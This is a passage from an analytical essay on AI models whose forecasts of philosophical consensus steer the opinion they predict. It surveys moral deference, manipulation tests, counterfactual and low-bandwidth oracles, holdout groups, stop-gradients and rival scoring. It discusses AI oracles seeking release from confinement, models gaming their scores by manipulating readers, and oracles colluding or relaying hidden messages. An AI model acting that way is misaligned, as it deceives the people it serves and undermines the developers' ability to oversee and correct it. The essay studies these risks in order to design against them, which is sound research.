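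Kelly also gives less weight to opinions people have not formed independently, as when colleagues have all consulted one AI model. He cites G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on the world, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Such influences can also give people reason to doubt their own views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, some philosophers think people should worry on realizing that a different upbringing would have given them different religious beliefs. A philosopher who discovered that a model had chosen a forecast for its effect would have a similar reason to reconsider any view the forecast had prompted.

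### Understanding and moral deference

It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a priest or an ethics professor said so, yet unobjectionable to rely on a meteorologist for the chance of rain. Sarah McGrath named this problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). The deference is "pure" when the person already knows the relevant facts about animals and farming and relies on somebody else only for the moral conclusion.

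*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) surveys possible explanations for why deferring to others on moral questions seems wrong. There may be no moral knowledge, or none that one person can pass to another by testimony. Deferring may also damage a person's character. The explanation most associated with Hills is that people should aim for moral understanding, which includes grasping why a claim is true and being able to apply the same reasons to new cases. For example, a person who has only been told that eating meat is wrong may not know whether the same reasons apply to eating oysters.

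*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, accepts that testimony gives at best knowledge without understanding, but denies that this makes it bad. Ignoring a reliable adviser does not improve a person's understanding of the question, and may deprive them of knowledge. Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, goes further, arguing that people can have a duty to defer because deferring reduces their risk of doing wrong. A technician who has to decide today whether to delete an AI system that might be conscious has more important concerns than whether she fully understands consciousness. *A plea for moral deference* rejects the assumption that there is anything wrong with deferring on moral questions.

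*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* connects this debate with the one about disagreement by arguing that moral deference seems suspicious because it looks like deferring to somebody who is no better placed to judge than oneself. If so, a model that was clearly a better judge would remove the problem, but philosophy has no answer key to show that a model is a better judge. A long record of accurate consensus forecasts would show only that the model was good at predicting opinion or influencing it, not that it was a good judge of ethics.

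The arguments for deference are also stronger for the technician than for a philosopher answering the 2040 survey. The technician needs the best available answer, wherever it comes from. Other people will treat the philosopher's answer as an independent judgement, so a philosopher who defers can mislead them even if deferring is reasonable. The survey could avoid this by asking for two answers, one based on the philosopher's own assessment of the arguments and one that also takes other people's opinions into account.

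### Two forecasts with the same effect

Suppose a model forecasts 50% acceptance of machine consciousness in 2040, and can publish that figure alone or with an argument that readers can check. Either version would raise acceptance from 30% to 40%, so the developer's score would be the same for both.

A forecast without an argument is only as reliable as the model that made it. Readers who know little about the subject may reasonably follow it, but they can't learn from it why the claim might be true. A sound argument doesn't depend on the model's reliability, because readers can assess it themselves. It can also give them the understanding that Hills values. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can provide this understanding when the listener works with the speaker instead of simply deferring. A reader who questions the model about each step of its argument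 might gain understanding this way.

Readers who can check an argument don't necessarily do so. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 663 people in the UK everyday dilemmas and then showed them advice that appeared to come from an AI they had been talking to. In one dilemma, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. The advice always favoured the selfish option. Some participants saw it with sensible reasons, some with only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and some with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

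Advice with sensible reasons was not significantly more persuasive than advice with none. Absurd reasons backfired, pushing people towards the unselfish option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice if it seems good enough, and look at the reasons mainly for signs that something has gone wrong. Krügel and colleagues had earlier shown in trolley experiments that ChatGPT's advice easily swayed people. In 2026, they also found that adding a short justification made no difference.

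These results may overstate how little people care about reasons. People already understand the appeal of an extra $100, so the sensible reasons may have told participants little new. A new argument about consciousness gives a philosopher more to think about. Still, a developer can't assume that a forecast persuaded people legitimately just because it came with a good argument. Some readers may have accepted the figure simply because the two pages accompanying it looked competent.

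Even careful checking of a model's arguments does not reveal the ones it left out. Suppose there are six good arguments for a claim and four against it, and the model publishes only the six. Readers could check every step, find no mistake, and still end up more confident in the claim than if they had seen all ten. They would need another way to find the missing arguments, such as a rival model or a critic with time to look.

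### What would opinion have been without the AI?

One way to avoid judging each argument would be to compare opinion with what it would have been without AI influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence this way for AI systems that serve people whose preferences change. It uses "natural reward evolution" to mean how those preferences would develop if the system did nothing. A system influences people if their preferences develop differently from that, and an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best strategy for achieving it influences people.

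The definition works well when applied to the straight line from earlier sections. Scoring the forecast on individual answers creates an incentive for influence, because the best forecast exaggerates the majority and so moves opinion. There is no such incentive when the score depends on the overall share, because the best forecast is then the baseline.

The bandwagon curve is a harder case for this definition because none of its three accurate forecasts leaves acceptance at the 30% baseline. Even a developer who rewards only accuracy creates an incentive for influence under the definition. The definition therefore can't distinguish a model that moves opinion to improve its score from one that moves opinion because any accurate forecast would.

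It is also unclear what "doing nothing" would mean for an AI model that philosophers already use. The developer could withhold the forecast while the model went on helping them search the literature, test arguments and draft papers. The model could refuse to discuss consciousness at all, but philosophers might then ask a competitor's model that gave similar answers. Or we could imagine a world in which nobody had built such models. Philosophers there would be free of AI influence, but they would have little reason to ask whether existing AI systems were conscious. Withholding forecasts can at most show what philosophers would think in the first case, where the model still influences them in other ways.

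The baseline also wouldn't deserve any special respect, because fashion, funding and famous teachers would still influence philosophers without the forecast. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but think the comparison with inaction is still useful in theory. They also think developers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

For consensus forecasts, it may be better to define opinion as unsteered if the model would have given the same forecast and arguments had readers' reactions not affected its reward. This definition allows AI to contribute to inquiry, as colleagues and books do. But it is hard to test, and opinion could still count as unsteered if the model's mistakes misled the whole profession.

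### Which preferences should count?

One could also ask people whether they approve of the influence, but their answer may depend on whether they give it before or after being influenced. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who can become a conspiracy theorist if an AI system shows him conspiracy content. At first, Bob rates being shown the content at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he rates being shown it at 100 and being left alone at −100.

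Suppose the system has three chances to show Bob the content. By his original preferences, showing it every time is worth −300 and leaving him alone is worth 30. By his later preferences, showing it every time is worth 300 and leaving him alone is worth −300. If each moment counts as Bob rates it at the time, showing him the content every time is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is still more than the 30 from leaving him alone.

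Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired, lying on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her into exercising, she becomes energized and is glad it did. Her numbers are exactly the same as Bob's, but while the original Bob seems the one to trust, many people would side with Diana's later preferences. A formula that uses only these numbers therefore can't both protect Bob and help Diana. Likewise, a philosopher may dislike the prospect of abandoning a view and later welcome having done so, whether propaganda or a brilliant argument changed their mind.

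Using hypothetical preferences can change the verdict again. Suppose Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist but would have lost interest if left alone. His initial preferences favour showing him more conspiracy content, while the preferences he would have developed favour stopping. The table lists the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
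|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits little except inaction |
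| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Can reward quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Scoring a model against the 2040 survey most resembles final reward, because the model has had 13 years to influence the people whose answers determine its score. Scoring it against 2027 opinions instead would prevent it from benefiting from that influence, but would treat any later discovery as a mistake. Coherent extrapolated volition, the idealized conclusion that no survey can measure, is an example of privileged reward.

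Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which allows an AI to influence a person only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the options that pass this test, it selects one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. In both Bob's and Diana's cases, the only option that passes is inaction.

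Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They add that there may be no definitive answer to what an AI should optimize when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that answers this question.

Philosophers may have an advantage over Bob, since many have preferences about how they change their minds. Someone who is sure that machines cannot be conscious may still want to hear a sound argument that they can, but not want to be swayed by a percentage alone. If philosophers held these preferences both before and after reading the forecast, a forecast with such an argument could pass a test like ParetoUD even if its readers disagreed about the conclusion. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot represent these preferences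 directly, because it evaluates the AI's actions and not changes from one set of preferences to another. They suggest adding evaluations of those changes to capture which influences are legitimate.

### Tests of manipulation

A less ambitious approach is to rule out the worst kinds of influence, such as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which Carroll also co-wrote, proposes assessing manipulation by looking at a system's incentives, its intent, how covert its influence is, and the harm it does.

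The incentive test gives the same result for both forms of the forecast. Readers' reactions to either form reduce the penalty by the same amount, so a model whose reward depends on the survey could gain equally from both. If the developer had trained the model only on questions that were already settled, it would have gained nothing by moving opinion with either form.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a definition of intent that does not require human-like desires. Under this definition, a system intends an effect if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. A model that exaggerated only because training had reinforced the habit would not meet this definition, whether or not it gave an argument. Exaggeration supported by an argument is more likely to look intentional, because anyone who explains something well considers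 how readers will respond. An investigator would have to find out whether the model was planning to make the argument clear or to improve its score.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking instead at the intentions of the designers or users, or asking whether the effect was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases. A developer who had measured the influence weight could foresee a 10-point shift from either forecast. Whether the developer did anything wrong would then depend on whether the shift was harmful.

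*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. Here the objective is a better score, and readers of either forecast might not know about it. The argument still seems less covert than the bare figure, because it includes some of the model's reasons, though not how the model selected them. If the developer printed a notice explaining the reward, neither forecast would count as manipulation, even if both moved opinion as far as before. Opinion might well move that far, because warning people about a biased writing assistant did not stop it from changing their views.

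*Strengthening the EU AI Act* also points out that some manipulation is open, such as a guilt trip. If the model added that by 2040 only people indifferent to suffering would still deny machine consciousness, its readers could see the pressure and still give in to it. A forecast alone can also exert open pressure by making a young philosopher afraid of ending up in a small minority.

Harm is hard to assess when nobody can check whether the new opinion is true. The clearest difference between an argument and a forecast is that readers who work through a good argument can use it on other questions, while those who adopt the forecast's figure learn only what their colleagues may think. But readers who only glance at the argument, as the laptop experiment suggests many might, gain little more from it than from the figure.

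For experiments, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses the change in people's beliefs as a measurable effect of manipulation. This makes sense when researchers know the model's hidden goal because they gave it one. Without that knowledge, the measure would not distinguish the two forecasts from each other, or from a good lecture that changed as many minds.

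## Can a forecast be scored on a world that did not see it?

A model can't gain from changing people's minds if the developer scores it only on people who never saw its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) used this idea to design an oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it from confinement, which would earn it the highest possible reward. An oracle that earned nothing from answers people had read would have no incentive to look for an answer that would get it released.

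### Scoring only the hidden answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke call their first design a counterfactual oracle. The developer asks a question whose answer can be checked later, and the oracle replies. A random event, called an erasure, then determines whether anybody sees the reply. Usually there is no erasure, and the developer ends the oracle's run with a reward of zero before anyone reads the reply. Occasionally there is an erasure, and an automated system stores the reply unread, waits for the real outcome and applies a proper scoring rule.

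The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's answer, F is the outcome, and S is the score. I equals 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it isn't. Only hidden answers count toward the score, and they cannot affect F, as proper scoring rules require. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the outcome it expects if nobody reads its answer.

In the earlier example with a 60% baseline, an influence weight w of 0.4 and scoring on individual answers, a published forecast of 80% had an average penalty of 0.232, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 60%. If the forecast is hidden, 60% of philosophers accept the claim regardless of what the forecast was. The penalty for 60% is still 0.24, but the penalty for 80% rises to 0.28. If only hidden forecasts are scored, hiding them less often makes rewards rarer but doesn't change which forecast is best.

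Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was hidden, the company made a fixed profit. If it was published, the company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction, so a company with a fixed profit of 6 made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network learned only from hidden predictions. Its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones, because it had learned what profits would be if its predictions stayed hidden. For the company in the example, the only correct published prediction was 10.5. The design removes the reward for influencing the outcome, but published predictions still influence it.

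*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, by Dai, restates the idea in terms of ordinary machine learning. The developer chooses the training cases at random after the model has answered, an approach Paul Christiano had described in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. A model trained on historical questions might detect that a question about 2040 differs from its training data and treat it differently. With random selection, the model cannot predict which of its answers about 2040 the developer will hide.

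Dai also lists problems the design leaves open. One is that training may produce a model that pursues something other than its score on the current question. Choosing among versions of the model by their record on published forecasts would also bring the incentive back.

### Limiting the possible answers

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, people read every answer, but the oracle must choose each one from a short list that the developer considers safe. They call this a low-bandwidth oracle because each answer carries little information. In the extreme case, the oracle can say only yes or no, and a one-word answer is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it.

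For a consensus forecast, the list could be a few percentages without reasons. Readers could still defer to the figure, but the model could no longer persuade them with arguments. A narrow range also limits how much deference can change the result. On the straight line with w = 0.4, the choice between 0% and 100% changes the result by 40 points. If the list runs only from 40% to 70%, the most it can change is 12 points, so the forecaster has less performative power.

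Steering the outcome can still lower the penalty when the forecast must come from the list, because the developer scores answers that people have read. Suppose the options are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and the baseline is again 60%. The closest option is 50%, but its average penalty is 0.25, compared with 0.2325 for 75%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer if the oracle's output is withheld is still the best if it is published. They think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by predicting it. The bandwagon curve, where a forecast of 90% makes itself true, is an example.

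Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that short answers that are safe separately could be dangerous together. Twenty yes-or-no answers, for example, have more than a million possible combinations. They advise settling the reward for each answer before asking for the next. Consensus forecasts take years to settle, so a developer following this advice could ask very few questions.

### Ten scored forecasts in a thousand

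A counterfactual oracle for philosophical consensus would produce very little training data. If the developer hides 1% of 1,000 forecasts, only ten receive a score. Suppose forecasts typically miss by 15 points in either direction. The average of ten misses is uncertain by about 5 points, so the developer couldn't reliably tell an unbiased model from one that leaned 5 points towards the majority. Hiding 10% of the forecasts would reduce the uncertainty to 1.5 points, but the public would lose 100 forecasts instead of ten. Rodemann and colleagues describe a general form of this trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

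The hidden forecasts would also have to stay hidden until the survey, so a 2027 forecast about 2040 would have to stay hidden for 13 years. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect users who are refused an answer to ask again in different words. Answers to related questions could also reveal a hidden forecast. For example, a philosopher who couldn't see the forecast for machine consciousness might ask how many colleagues will think that consciousness depends only on information processing. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out putting a hidden question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. A company with a popular chatbot would have to make it refuse the hidden question and related ones from every user until 2040.

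The developer could avoid much of this by scoring the hidden answers against something other than the profession's opinion. In *Contest*, a 2019 post, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual design were questions about what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. In one entry, the oracle would predict the best future posts on a research forum.

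A philosophical version might use panels, since a small group is much easier to isolate than a profession. The developer would promise that whenever it hid an answer, 12 philosophers would spend a year on the question without AI, and their vote would determine the score. Each published answer would then estimate what such a panel would have concluded. With 1,000 questions, the developer would need only about ten panels and would have the results in a year instead of 13.

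But a panel's vote is not the later consensus of philosophers, and its members would already have formed opinions while other AI forecasts were circulating. A commenter on the forum entry raised a similar problem, asking what would happen if another AI had written some of the posts to manipulate readers. The proposed remedy was a private forum.

### An answer about another world

Every published answer from a counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody read it. *Contest* acknowledges that the answer might mean nothing real to its readers because "it's about another world, that we don't inhabit". Heitzig objects that if the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes the wrong world as soon as somebody reads it. Heitzig prefers to ask what will happen after people read the answer, although more than one answer may then be accurate.

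This objection does not apply to the straight line, where the baseline is also the only accurate public forecast. On the bandwagon curve with a baseline of 30%, the oracle announces 30%, but only 20% of philosophers accept the claim. The developer could reduce the confusion by publishing the figure as "30% if nobody had seen this forecast", but that would still not tell readers what will actually happen.

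Forecasts that allow for their own effect can be even less informative, as Armstrong's *Predicting perverse donors* shows. A donor has written you a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks you to predict the donation. If the donor will then give £1 less than you predict, the only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor will instead give £1 more than you predict, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Neither prediction depends on the amount of the original cheque.

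Armstrong accepts that such donors are implausible, and that in practice a self-confirming prediction will often be close to what would have happened anyway. He is more concerned about predictions that suggest a new course of action. A business owner told that next year's profit will be zero may close the company, which makes the prediction true. A forecast that a branch of philosophy will have almost no specialists by 2040 could also come true if it led students to avoid the field and departments to stop hiring.

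Readers sometimes want to know what would happen without the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks hope to prevent them, so they want predictions that will prove false. For example, an oracle might predict that most philosophers would come to accept a particular bad argument if they did not see its forecast. Philosophers who saw the forecast could then examine the argument before it spread.

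The method also works only if people don't behave too strangely when no answer appears, as a commenter on the donor post noted. Philosophers who were used to seeing forecasts might notice the ten missing ones and argue about what they contained. They would be less likely to notice if the developer also left many other questions unasked.

Another approach is to ask the model to imagine that nobody will read its answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking how probable an event would be if the output had no influence, for instance because somebody deleted it immediately. The paper warns that if this assumption contradicts the model's training data, any probability could appear valid. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* likewise confines the erasures to an imagined world that the oracle uses for planning. Both methods let the developer publish every forecast,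 but no survey could then be used to check whether the model had correctly imagined the world without its answer.

### More than one oracle

Hiding one model's answer achieves little if a similar model publishes the same one. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if people read the other oracle's answer but not its own. The two can settle only on fixed points, which counterfactual oracles were supposed to avoid.

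The bandwagon curve shows how this could happen. Suppose philosophers react to whichever forecast they can see, and model B publishes 50%. When model A's forecast is hidden, philosophers see only B's, and 55% of them accept the claim, so A learns to forecast 55%. B then learns from the reaction to A's forecast, and both forecasts climb to 90%, as a single retrained model's did earlier.

A commenter on Dai's post noted that the oracles would learn from each other in this way unless their developers coordinated which answers to hide, for example by using the same random numbers. If two companies each hid 1% of their answers independently, both would hide their answers to the same question only once in 10,000 questions. With shared random numbers, this would happen once in 100. Every other company with a widely read model would have to coordinate with them too.

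Even a single company could have this problem if its forecasts covered overlapping periods. Philosophers who had read other forecasts published in 2030 would determine the score of a hidden 2027 forecast about 2040. In the 2019 contest, a participant called cousin_it won $150 for a more alarming version of the problem, in which each oracle predicts a text that includes a later oracle's prediction, so a hostile AI in the distant future could pass a message back along the chain. The proposed fix was to stop using oracles for N days whenever an oracle that predicts N days ahead has an erasure. With 13-year forecasts, a first hidden answer in 2027 would shut the service down until 2040.

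Oracles might also cooperate without communicating. A counterfactual oracle is not rewarded for its published answers, so it can use them to make opinion more predictable when another oracle's answer is hidden, without reducing its own reward. If each oracle expects the other to reason the same way, both can benefit, which is known as acausal trade. In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong conceded that such cooperation would defeat both of his designs. However, it requires models that can predict one another's reasoning and act on it, and training a model on its own hidden answers does not directly reward it for helping another model. Two similar models could drift to the same fixed point without any such reasoning, and this drift seems a more pressing problem for consensus forecasts than acausal trade.

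### Sealed and delayed forecasts

A developer who mainly wanted to test a model could seal all 1,000 forecasts until their surveys took place, then score every one. To prove later that nobody had altered the forecasts, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each, a short code calculated from its text. But nobody could use the forecasts in the meantime, and the developer would also have to restrict access to the model, because anyone with access could ask it the same questions. Sealing therefore best suits a research model that the developer never releases. That model's record may be a poor guide to a public model, which can take into account that people will read its answers.

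Delayed publication would let people use some of the forecasts. Suppose that in 2027 a model predicts the results of surveys in both 2029 and 2040. The developer keeps both forecasts private until the 2029 results arrive, scores the first, and then publishes the second. The developer gets a score on every question within two years, and the model's forecasts have not affected it. But the 2040 forecast will be public before the 2040 survey, so it will never have a score free of its own influence. A model that is good at predicting two years ahead may also be bad at predicting 13 years ahead.

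When the process is repeated, a published forecast can influence the scores of later ones. Suppose a forecast published in 2029 raises acceptance from 60% to 72%, and the change lasts. An accurate sealed forecast in the next round would then be 72%. If the developer scores it on individual answers, its average penalty is about 0.20 instead of 0.24, so the model gets a better score for having made opinion more lopsided in the previous round. Scoring each round separately weakens this incentive, but some of the algorithms that Krueger and colleagues tested still learned to make later rounds easier.

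### Communities that never see the forecast

A developer could hide each forecast from some people instead of hiding a few forecasts from everyone. It might choose half of all philosophy departments at random, show the forecast only to those, and score it on the other half. The developer would then be able to score all 1,000 forecasts, and each would still have readers.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar method for predicting disease. It discusses a score that estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to patients with high scores, so fewer of those patients become ill. If researchers then update the score using these results, it will underestimate the risk. Under the proposed method, nobody calculates a score for one group of patients, called the holdout set,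 and researchers train the next version on that group's results.

A small holdout set makes the next version of the score inaccurate, while a large one leaves more patients without a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total harm from these two effects need grow only in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N people. In a population 1,000 times larger, the harm per person is then ten times lower. Philosophy is a small profession, so it would benefit less from this effect of scale than medicine does.

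The researchers also stress that people who were scored but not treated cannot replace a true holdout set. Similarly, a developer couldn't rely on philosophers who said they had ignored the forecast, because the participants in Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment were poor judges of how much advice had influenced them.

A random holdout group also lets the developer measure how strongly the forecast influences its readers. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) compares this to a clinical trial of the score itself. The departments that don't see the forecast supply the baseline. In the 2040 example, with a forecast of 50%, acceptance would have been 30% in those departments and 40% among readers. Readers would have moved 10 of the 20 points between the baseline and the forecast, so the developer could have calculated that w was 10 / 20, or 0.5.

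Unless forecasts include some randomness, it is hard to tell whether they influenced acceptance or only predicted it well. Claims with strong support tend to get both high forecasts and high acceptance, whether or not anybody reads the forecasts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that if a model's predictions are fully determined by the facts of each case, even a complete record of them is generally not enough to identify their effect. Adding small random changes to the predictions solves the problem, but the developer would then knowingly publish slightly wrong figures.

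Rounding forecasts may help detect their influence without adding random errors. Claims with forecasts of 44% and 46% probably have similar support, but if the developer rounds to the nearest 10%, readers see 40% and 50%. A sudden jump in acceptance between the two would be evidence that the published forecasts influenced readers.

These methods become less reliable when philosophers in different departments talk to each other. Suppose, in the 2040 example, philosophers in the holdout departments hear about the forecast from colleagues, and it affects them 40% as much as it affects readers. Their acceptance rises from 30% to 34%, and the estimate of w falls from 0.5 to 6 / 16, or 0.375. The forecast also appears to miss by 16 points instead of 20.

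Contact also restores some of the reward for steering. With the 60% baseline and w = 0.4, if half the effect reaches the holdout departments, their influence weight is 0.2. If the developer scores the forecast on those departments' individual answers, the forecast that scores best is about 63%. This still exaggerates the baseline, but by much less than the 80% that scores best when everyone reads the forecast.

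Some of the forecast's influence would affect both groups equally. If the forecast led journals to publish more papers on machine consciousness, philosophers in both groups would read them, and the comparison would miss the effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave spill-over between people to future work. Philosophers who work in different languages probably influence each other less, but there are few language communities, so assigning them at random might not produce comparable groups.

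Assigning whole departments also makes the results less precise. Suppose 20 departments with 15 philosophers each see the forecast and another 20 do not. If opinions within a department have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 philosophers in each group provide only as much information as about 79 independent people. The standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 8 points, so the 10-point effect in the 2040 example could easily be due to chance. If the developer reassigned departments for each of 25 questions, and the forecasts had a similar influence on each, the standard error of the average effect would fall to about 1.6 points.

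Withholding forecasts could also be unfair to the philosophers who don't receive them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend the practice in medicine because it limits the harm from inaccurate predictions to a small group, whereas a badly updated risk score would harm everyone. Philosophers would lose little if the forecast were only a percentage, but could lose more if it came with a valuable new argument. The developer could give the argument to everyone and withhold only the percentage, but the model could still improve its score by writing a more persuasive argument.

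## Can scoring and training be changed so that steering does not pay?

Hiding forecasts removes the reward for influence, but it leaves the public with fewer forecasts or the developer with less training data. Other remedies let the developer publish every forecast, but change the training method or the score so that a model gains nothing by moving opinion.

### Treating the outcome as fixed

A stop-gradient instructs a training algorithm to treat some quantity as a constant. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study what happens when that quantity is the outcome of a forecast. Such training does not account for the forecast's effect on opinion, and neither does ordinary gradient descent on survey results.

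The effect is visible in the slope of the penalty. In the example with a 60% baseline, an influence weight w of 0.4 and scoring on individual answers, the slope at a forecast r is

2(r − f(r)) + w(1 − 2r)

The first part of the slope is the effect of changing the forecast while opinion stays the same, and the second is the effect of the resulting change in opinion. At a forecast of 60%, the first part is zero and the second is −0.08, so an algorithm that follows the full slope raises the forecast. It stops at 80%, where the parts are 0.24 and −0.24 and cancel. A stop-gradient removes the second part, so the forecast settles at 60%.

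Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is the best fit to the outcome it produces only if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the outcome it would cause. They describe a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses the forecast that best matches the oracle's current belief about the outcome, and the other updates that belief in response to the forecast. The game is in equilibrium, with neither part able to improve its position, only at a fixed point.

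Training in small steps can also reach fixed points that full retraining misses. In the contrary profession where f(r) = 1 − r, retrained forecasts alternated between 60% and 40% forever. If the developer moves the forecast only a quarter of the way towards each survey result, the forecast goes from 60% to 55%, then to 52.5%, and on towards 50%. Treutlein and Hudson show that small enough steps approach a nearby fixed point whenever the reaction curve's slope there is below 1, however strongly people react against the forecast. But each step requires another survey.

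On the bandwagon curve, such training ends at 20% or 90% depending on the first forecast, just as retraining does. One developer might start from current opinion, say 45%, and another from 50%. That choice has nothing to do with whether the claim is true, yet it would determine whether 20% or 90% of the profession came to accept it.

Oesterheld and colleagues argue that a model trained this way could still be safer than one that chooses the fixed point with the best score, because it doesn't select the outcome to serve any goal. Treutlein and Hudson agree, but think the safest oracles would predict only things they can't influence.

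### Stop-gradients for language models

A stop-gradient is easy to add when the algorithm can calculate how the penalty changes with the forecast. Developers often train language models by trial and reward instead, which can reinforce forecasts that scored well by changing opinion. Treutlein and Hudson warn that policy gradients, a common method of this kind, can lead back to the performatively optimal forecast (80% in the example). Estimating a score for each possible forecast and choosing the best can have the same result. Choosing among learning algorithms by their total penalty can also restore the incentive to steer, as choosing among model versions does.

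Treutlein and Hudson mention a related technique, decoupled approval, which samples the answer that the system acts on separately from the answer that receives feedback. A developer could adapt it by having the model answer each question twice, publishing one answer and rewarding the other. The rewarded forecast can't have changed the survey because nobody read it, so making its arguments more persuasive can't raise its score. On the straight line, the forecasts would settle at 60%. Every question would still have a published forecast, and the developer would need no extra surveys.

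This doesn't help choose between 20% and 90% on the bandwagon curve. A model that could reason about its own training might also use the published answer to make opinion easier to predict for the unpublished answer, much as two counterfactual oracles could help each other.

### Scoring a forecaster against a rival

Hudson changes the score instead of the training algorithm. Two forecasters answer the same question, and each receives its ordinary penalty minus its rival's. This makes the competition zero-sum, so whatever one gains, the other loses.

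Under Brier's rule, the average penalty is again (r − p)² + p(1 − p), where p is the share of philosophers who accept the claim. The unpredictability term is the same for both forecasters, so it disappears when the developer subtracts one penalty from the other:

(r₁ − p)² − (r₂ − p)²

A more one-sided profession is easier for both to predict, by the same amount, and so gives neither an advantage.

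Suppose the developer publishes the first forecaster's answer, shows it to the second, and keeps the second's answer private until the survey. If the first publishes 80%, 68% of philosophers accept the claim, and the second anticipates this and correctly forecasts 68%. Under ordinary scoring, publishing 80% instead of 60% would have lowered the first forecaster's penalty by 0.008. When it is scored against the second forecaster, publishing 80% makes it lose by 0.0144, the square of its 12-point error, while publishing 60% results in a tie.

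On the bandwagon curve, all three accurate forecasts lead to a draw. The first forecaster no longer has a reason to prefer 90%, but it has no reason to avoid it either.

The developer has to be careful about what it publishes, because publishing the average of the two forecasts rewards a forecaster for making its rival's prediction less accurate. Suppose the second forecaster chooses 90%. On the bandwagon curve, the first can then win by forecasting 0%. The published average is 45%, after which 43.3% of philosophers accept the claim. Both forecasts are far off, but the first misses by 43.3 points and the second by 46.7.

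The rival also has to be well informed. An uninformed rival that always forecasts 50% has a penalty of 0.25 regardless of what philosophers think. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which forecast is best, so the first forecaster goes back to publishing 80%.

If the rival has the baseline but doesn't use the published forecast, the forecaster with readers can beat it by leading opinion away from the baseline whenever influence is strong (w above one half), as in the earlier comparison of two model versions. Showing the rival the published forecast before it answers fixes this, provided the rival can predict how philosophers will react.

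Two forecasters can't both improve their scores by colluding, because the scores always add up to zero. They could still cooperate if training had given them some other goal, such as wide acceptance of the claim. On the bandwagon curve, they could pursue that goal without lowering either score by both forecasting 90%. The company that owns them might care more about advertising its accuracy than about which of its models won. If it kept whichever pair had the best public record, it would be rewarding influence again.

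### Markets and decisions

Competition among many small forecasters also weakens the incentive to steer, as in the earlier example of ten equally popular AI models. Treutlein and Hudson show the same for a market whose public forecast is the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by how much money each trader has.

This no longer holds when one trader is large. In the straight-line example, if one trader holds 90% of the money and many tiny traders share the rest, the large trader does best by forecasting about 74%. The market then shows 73%, and 65% of philosophers accept the claim. The tiny traders correctly forecast 65%, so a reader would do better to follow them than the market. But if everybody followed them, their forecasts would influence opinion instead of the market's.

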